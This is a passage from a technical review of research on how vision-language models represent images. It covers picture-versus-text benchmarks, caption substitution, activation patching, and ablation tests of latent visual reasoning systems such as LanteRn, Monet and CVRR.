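| Weight | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Setting and similar facts | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Colour | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Average, including size | 14.7 | 43.4 |

A model scores 0 if it always gives the usual answer or always follows the picture, so the 2.8% isn't the share of pictures in which the models counted correctly. When told to ignore the evidence, the models did so about equally often for pictures (68.9%) and sentences (69.5%). When told to consider it, they followed 45.7% of pictures and 73.9% of sentences. The difference between pictures and sentences therefore comes almost entirely from the models failing to follow pictures when told to consider them.

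Li and colleagues argue that perception isn't the cause. They trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens of three frozen models. Human annotators found the unusual leg count in 93–98% of the redrawn animals, although the models scored near zero on questions about these pictures. The generator had never seen such animals in training, so the information must have come from the tokens.

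However, a sentence about a horse with five legs includes the number, so the model can copy it, whereas with a drawing it has to count. Li and colleagues accept that the sentences give an upper bound rather than a fair comparison. Their results also suggest that the extra work matters, because the gap is 58 points for counting but only 16 for colour, which a model can read off directly. For counting, Nikankin and colleagues used a fairer text version, a list of words that the model also had to count.

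Li and colleagues then used activation patching to find where a model resolves the conflict between evidence and prior knowledge. The original models rarely followed both instructions, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on pictures from the "setting" category, which raised average pair accuracy to 52.7%. They ran the same picture and question under each instruction and copied the attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from a limited band of middle to upper layers switched the preferred answer. The widest band was layers 10–21 in Qwen3.5-4B.

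They also learned a single direction $u$ of length 1 that controls the choice, and set the final token's component along it to a fixed value $c$:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ favours the picture and another favours prior knowledge. Setting $c$ in the original models, with no instruction in the prompt, raised pair accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7%, while using a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. So a model's reliance on the picture is partly adjustable. But the result doesn't show in what format the colour or number arrives, because both patching runs contained the same picture.

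### Pictures in place of words

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, replaced individual words in written exam questions with pictures, such as a picture of playing cards for the word "cards". Their benchmark has 1,516 questions and 6,946 pictures. They kept only questions that a filtering model answered correctly from the text, got wrong without the replaced words, and answered correctly again when captions replaced the pictures. All 42 models they tested did worse with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points (19.6 on average).

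Pictures take up more tokens than words, so the longer input might have caused the drop. To test this, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size as the pictures. Accuracy in nine models stayed within one point of the text-only score. The researchers also replaced each word with an image of the written word. Seven of the nine models lost 0.4–7.0 points, much less than with pictures of the objects. The other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lost almost as much as with pictures of the objects.

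The seven stronger models can therefore use information that enters through the vision encoder nearly as well as typed text. This is evidence against the idea that all image tokens are in a format the language model struggles to reason with. Tokens for ordinary objects could still be in such a format, because written words in an image may produce more text-like tokens than a picture of a pack of cards does.

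Most of the remaining gap seems to come from recognising what a picture stands for. Two people who had to choose the intended concept from four options were right in 92.0% and 89.2% of 213 cases. Questions contain 4.6 pictures on average, so if errors were independent, a person would misread at least one picture in a third or more of them. But Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4.2 points (7.7 when the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with a different filtering model), so the pictures evidently contain enough information for a strong model, and ambiguity can't explain the whole gap.

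Lack of training also contributes to the gap. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on additional instructions in which pictures replaced some of the words, and the gap shrank to 16.7 points. Training on text-only versions of the same instructions left it at 26.8 points. Models trained to reason had smaller gaps than other models (10.1 points against 25.5), but prompting a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

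### Replacing the picture with a caption

The reverse approach is to remove the picture and supply a caption. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight VLMs on nine benchmarks, with captions that InternVL3-14B had written. They also tested the models with no image, a blank image and random noise. Two ratios summarise the results, with $A$ as accuracy:

$$\text{caption substitution} = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{caption}}}{A_{\text{image}}}, \qquad \text{visual dependence} = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{no image}}}{A_{\text{image}}}$$

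A caption substitution near 0 means the caption works about as well as the picture. In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the caption worked as well or better. For some benchmarks, this is because the picture hardly matters. On MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. The picture matters much more on CountBench, a counting benchmark, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 9.5% without the image, but a caption recovered nearly all of the loss.

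Captions did worse on CLEVR, whose questions are about the shapes, colours and positions of simple objects. In one example, the caption described a small, partly hidden yellow cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model answered "a cylinder". It answered correctly when given the picture, so its internal representation of the picture must have contained something the caption lacked. This could still have been in a text-like format, since a model might represent "cube" in a way that resembles the word even when another model's caption gets the shape wrong.

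The success of captions is just as ambiguous. It shows that words are enough for the benchmark, but not whether a model that sees the picture uses anything like words internally. For example, a caption that mentions six headsets is enough to answer how many there are, but a model given the picture could reach "six" through a purely visual code.

Even higher scores with captions than with images aren't clear evidence that models work better with text. Based on the published ratios, InternVL3.5-30B scored about 57% on MMMU with captions, 45% with images and 48% with neither. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* suggests that this model recalls answers from pretraining and that the image interferes. But the model that wrote the captions scored 57.4% on the same benchmark from the images, so the captions may have helped only because that model read the images better than InternVL3.5-30B did.

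### The same problem, read and then solved

Mathematics problems allow a closer match, because an image of a problem can contain the same information as the typed version. In *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CrossMath, which presents each problem as text, as an image and as both together. Human annotators checked that all three versions contain the same relevant information. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 models in that study did best with text alone. Because the text already contains everything the model needs, missing information can't explain any drop in accuracy when the image is added.

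The size of the gap varies between models. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 79.9% of a set of problems as text and 73.9% as images. On a smaller sample, the gap was only 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 1.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B. A difference in format can explain little when the gap is that small, at least on problems of this kind.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds a control that separates reading a problem from solving it. The model also receives the text extracted from the image, which makes it possible to split the gap into two parts:

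$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = \big(A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{extracted}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{extracted}} - A_{\text{image}}\big)$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with the original text, 78% with text extracted from the image and 65% with the image itself. Misreading would account for 2 points of the 15-point gap between the original text and the image, leaving 13 points. The paper finds that models can recover a problem's content from the image and still solve the problem less well when they work directly from the image, which it calls a "reasoning-access gap".

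Even this gap may have causes other than format. A model may read more carefully when its only task is to transcribe, so the second part could still include some perception errors. Late alignment between image tokens and text may also contribute, as the gains from back-patching suggest. Models may also reason less when they see an image. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* describes work by Sun and colleagues in which models gave far shorter answers, and skipped calculations, when given the same text as an image.

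Late alignment and a modality-specific format are especially hard to distinguish by behaviour alone, because both predict that a model will transcribe a problem correctly and solve the transcription, but fail to solve the problem from the image. Interventions can separate them. If alignment is only late, back-patching should help and vectors copied from the typed problem should work. If the format is specific to images, the copied vectors should fail even when the model solves the problem from the image.

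## Visual tokens generated during reasoning

An ordinary VLM receives the image once and writes any intermediate steps in words. In latent visual reasoning, researchers train a model to produce a few continuous vectors between the question and the answer, and train these vectors to resemble the features of a helpful image, such as a close-up of the relevant object. The model feeds each vector back into itself without turning it into a word, so part of the reasoning could be visual.

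These systems test whether a model can reason in a non-verbal format, not which format ordinary VLMs use. If the answers depended on the vectors, that would show a language model can work with intermediate steps that it never puts into words. A negative result would be evidence about the new training, and the image tokens of ordinary VLMs could still have any of the four formats. Non-verbal vectors may also still be text-like, because their training targets usually come from image features, and Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens often match words in context from the start.

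### How LanteRn is trained and run

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, examine four systems, including their own, LanteRn. Each of its training examples has a picture, a question, an answer and an intermediate image, usually a crop of the region that matters. For the running example, this would be a crop of the red square. A frozen vision encoder processes the crop, and averaging reduces its features to a fixed number $K$ of target vectors $z^*_k$. The model learns to predict both the text and the targets:

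$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z, x) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and question, $y_t$ are the $T$ text tokens, $\hat z_k$ are the vectors the model produces, $\ell$ measures their distance from the targets, and $\gamma$ is the weight on that distance. During this stage, LanteRn receives the target vectors as its input $z$, so it learns to answer using ideal vectors. A second stage drops the targets and uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

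After training, the system works as follows:

1. The model reads the picture and question and writes text until it produces a marker that opens a latent block.
2. It feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.
3. The program inserts a closing marker, and the model continues in text. It can now attend to the new vectors as well as to the original picture.

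The other systems differ mainly in their targets. LVR encodes the whole image and selects the features of the relevant region, which preserves context. ILVR produces several blocks of vectors. Monet takes its targets from the hidden states of a teacher model that has seen the crop. Mirage, which Viveiros and colleagues did not test, compresses the features of intermediate images.

### Replacing the vectors

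Viveiros and colleagues replaced the generated vectors with zeros, random noise, or vectors from a crop of an unrelated picture. They also tried skipping the block. The table gives accuracy in per cent on parts of BLINK, a test of visual perception, and on V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs.

| System | BLINK, own vectors | BLINK, four replacements | V\*, own vectors | V\*, four replacements |
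|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 | 59–62 | 63 | 46–65 |
| LVR | 68 | 70–76 | 80 | 80–81 |
| LanteRn | 65 | 65–67 | 72 | 70–71 |
| Monet | 63 | 60–64 | 82 | 78–80 |

For every system and benchmark, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of the original. This criterion is lenient, because with four replacements and only 265 and 191 questions in the benchmarks, one will often come that close by chance. A test on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, a dataset of questions with marked regions, gives better evidence. LanteRn scored 83% with its own vectors and 82% with every replacement. Supplying the ideal vectors also gave 83%, so poor vectors can't be the only reason the model ignores them.

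Some replacements did cause large drops. An earlier training stage of Monet fell from 76% to 41% on VisCoT when the vectors were replaced with zeros, but scored 75% with vectors from an unrelated crop. The vectors apparently had to look normal, but didn't have to represent the picture in question.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, obtained similar results. When they set all of Monet's vectors to the same value, accuracy on V\* went from 82.7% to 83.3%. On two other benchmarks of detailed perception, it went from 71.1% to 70.1% (HR-Bench-4K) and from 46.9% to 46.2% (MME-RealWorld-Lite). On a route-planning task, Mirage after its second training stage scored 77.0% normally, 77.2% with identical vectors and 76.2% with pure noise. Vectors close to zero reduced its score to 35.5%, but they also made the model repeat itself, so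 this drop doesn't show that the model had lost information about the route. After only the first training stage, its score stayed between 64.0% and 65.0% under every replacement.

### Contents, markers and format

If the contents hardly matter, the benefit of these systems must come from something else. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the contents of the vectors from the markers around them and from the format, meaning the block's presence, position and length. The table shows the results for three checkpoints, averaged over four perception benchmarks.

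| Checkpoint | Normal | Contents set to zero | Random contents | Markers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, stage 1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 3.2 |
| Mirage, stage 2 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| LVR | 66.8 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 45.1 |

In some systems, the markers control the reasoning process. When Guo and colleagues zeroed them in the first stage of ILVR, the model opened one latent block after another without finishing, and accuracy fell by 65 points. These results do not show that the markers contain visual information.

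A less destructive test keeps the markers and removes everything between them. Guo and colleagues ran it on the questions that a system answered correctly with the latent block but not without it. With only the markers, ILVR and a new system called MVH still answered 78–100% of these questions correctly on each benchmark. Monet is a partial exception. Its final version answered only 43% correctly on average, although some of its figures are based on just two questions. Replacing the contents of the block also lowered scores by 2.4–2.7 points in both Monet versions. Monet's vectors may therefore contribute a little.

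Guo and colleagues designed MVH to make its vectors as informative as possible. Its targets combine averages over regions of the intermediate image with features of the patches most relevant to the question. MVH's vectors varied much more between pictures than those of ILVR and Monet. Replacing them still lowered accuracy by only about one point, so a model can evidently leave vectors unused even when they vary with the input.

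They also copied vectors between examples with different answers. The models gave the other example's answer in 5.3–12.7% of cases, which the paper compares with a chance rate of 25%. That comparison is misleading because a model that is right two thirds of the time would choose a particular one of the three wrong options only about 11% of the time. The result is therefore what we would expect if the vectors transferred nothing. In another test, they blanked the picture and inserted vectors from a run that had included it. MVH then answered 16 of 58 questions correctly, compared with 13 of 57 without the vectors and 49 of 58 with the picture. This sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the vectors.

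### Why training leaves the vectors unused

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, because a crop shows only what the picture already shows and the model can therefore answer without the vectors. To test this, they retrained LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of target vectors. This version reached 79%, the same as one trained and tested with the ideal vectors.

They then blacked out the relevant region in the picture and left it visible only in the crop. A model trained this way scored 75% with the ideal vectors and 59–61% with replacements. LanteRn can therefore learn to use the vectors when they contain information it can't get elsewhere.

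A second dataset asks the model to rotate a Tetris-like shape and choose the result from four options.

| Vectors supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| From another example | 30 |
| Noise | 26 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| Placeholders in training and testing | 34 |

The model clearly reads the ideal vectors, but this doesn't mean that it reasons with them. Judging by the sample record in the appendix, the intermediate image shows the shape already rotated, so the model only has to match it to one of the options. When the model produces its own vectors, it would have to do the rotation itself, and it performs no better than with placeholders.

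The generated vectors are also nearly the same for every picture. On VisCoT, LanteRn's generated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97–0.98 across examples, compared with 0.60 for the targets. A constant offset could inflate these similarities, but it would affect a ranking test less. When the researchers ranked 300 targets by similarity to a generated vector, the correct target was in the top ten at most 10% of the time in any system, compared with 3.3% by chance. One plausible cause is the loss, because a model that can't identify the right target can keep its expected error low by predicting something close to the average of the targets. Errors also build up as each vector feeds into the next, but giving LVR the ideal vectors for the first six steps raised the seventh vector's similarity to its target only from 0.43 to 0.48.

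Li and colleagues replaced the intermediate images in Monet's training data with written descriptions, removed poor examples, and trained a model called CapImagine. It scored 85.9% on V\* and 54.8% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, compared with 83.3% and 46.9% for Monet. Most of the gain on MME-RealWorld-Lite comes from the cleaner data, since a model trained on the same examples with a placeholder instead of the descriptions scored 82.7% on V\* and 53.5% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The descriptions do affect CapImagine's answers, because rewriting them to support a wrong conclusion reduced its V\* score to 22.5%. But this is a much stronger intervention than adding noise, so the drop isn't comparable with the small changes in Monet.

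### Removing the other routes to the image

All of these systems can still attend to the picture when they answer, which leaves them another route to the answer. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, close that route. Their system, CVRR, runs Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the picture and question up to layer 21 and takes the vectors at the question tokens as its latent state $h_1$. It then applies a lightly trained copy of layer 21 three more times. Each time, the question tokens can attend again to the same stored image tokens:

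$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(h_{t-1}, v), \qquad t = 2, 3, 4$$

$v$ stands for the image tokens and $f$ for the adapted layer. Before the model answers, the program deletes the image tokens and everything else computed from the picture except $h_4$. Park and colleagues also retrained six earlier latent-reasoning systems, including LVR and Monet, under the same restriction. The table shows percentage accuracy. MMVP consists of pairs of similar pictures, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

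| System | V\* | MMVP pairs | BLINK | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned on CVRR's data | 80.6 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| CVRR | 81.2 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.7 |
| Best of the six earlier systems, restricted | 39.8 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 33.1 |

The earlier systems did little better than a model without the picture, which scored 35.6% on V\*, so forcing a model to use its latent vectors is not enough to make them informative. But the comparison with CVRR is uneven because CVRR starts from states that already contain most of the visual information. Passing on $h_1$ without further steps or training gave 75.4% on V\*. The extra steps added 5.8 points on V\*, or 11 questions, but raised the score on MMVP pairs from 22.7% to 52.7%. A version trained without renewed access to the image tokens reached only 18.0% on those pairs, so the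 extra steps seem to extract further visual detail.

Replacing the latent state with one from an example with a different answer reduced accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 14.0%. On MMVP, using the state from the other picture with the same question reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. The two MMVP figures add up to 100%, as they should if the two pictures have opposite answers and the state alone determines which one the model gives. The design guarantees that the answer depends on the state, so the swaps confirm that the restriction works but don't show how the model would behave without it.

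With noise in place of the latent state, giving the model access to the picture again raised accuracy only from 35.6% to 44.5%. A model trained to depend on its latent state thus makes limited use of the picture even when it is available. This dependence varies between base models. Swapping the state lowered accuracy by 57.1 points in InternVL3-9B but by only 7.3 points in Gemma-3-4B, where accuracy was just 40.3% before the swap.

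### What this leaves open about format

CVRR shows that a model can process visual information further without writing words, and that its answer can depend on the result. It doesn't show that this processing is visual in format. Park and colleagues never train the latent state to match image features. The state consists of the question tokens' vectors, and we can't infer their format from their position in the text.

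The failures of the other systems don't favour a text-like format either. A model that ignores a vector because the picture already gives it the answer might still have been able to reason with that vector. The results with masked pictures and Tetris-like shapes show that a language model can read vectors made from image features in the middle of its reasoning, but not that it can produce useful ones. Even the Tetris-like task may not require a format beyond words, because the four options in the sample record are the same shape in different orientations, and a description such as "turned 270 degrees clockwise" is enough to tell them apart.
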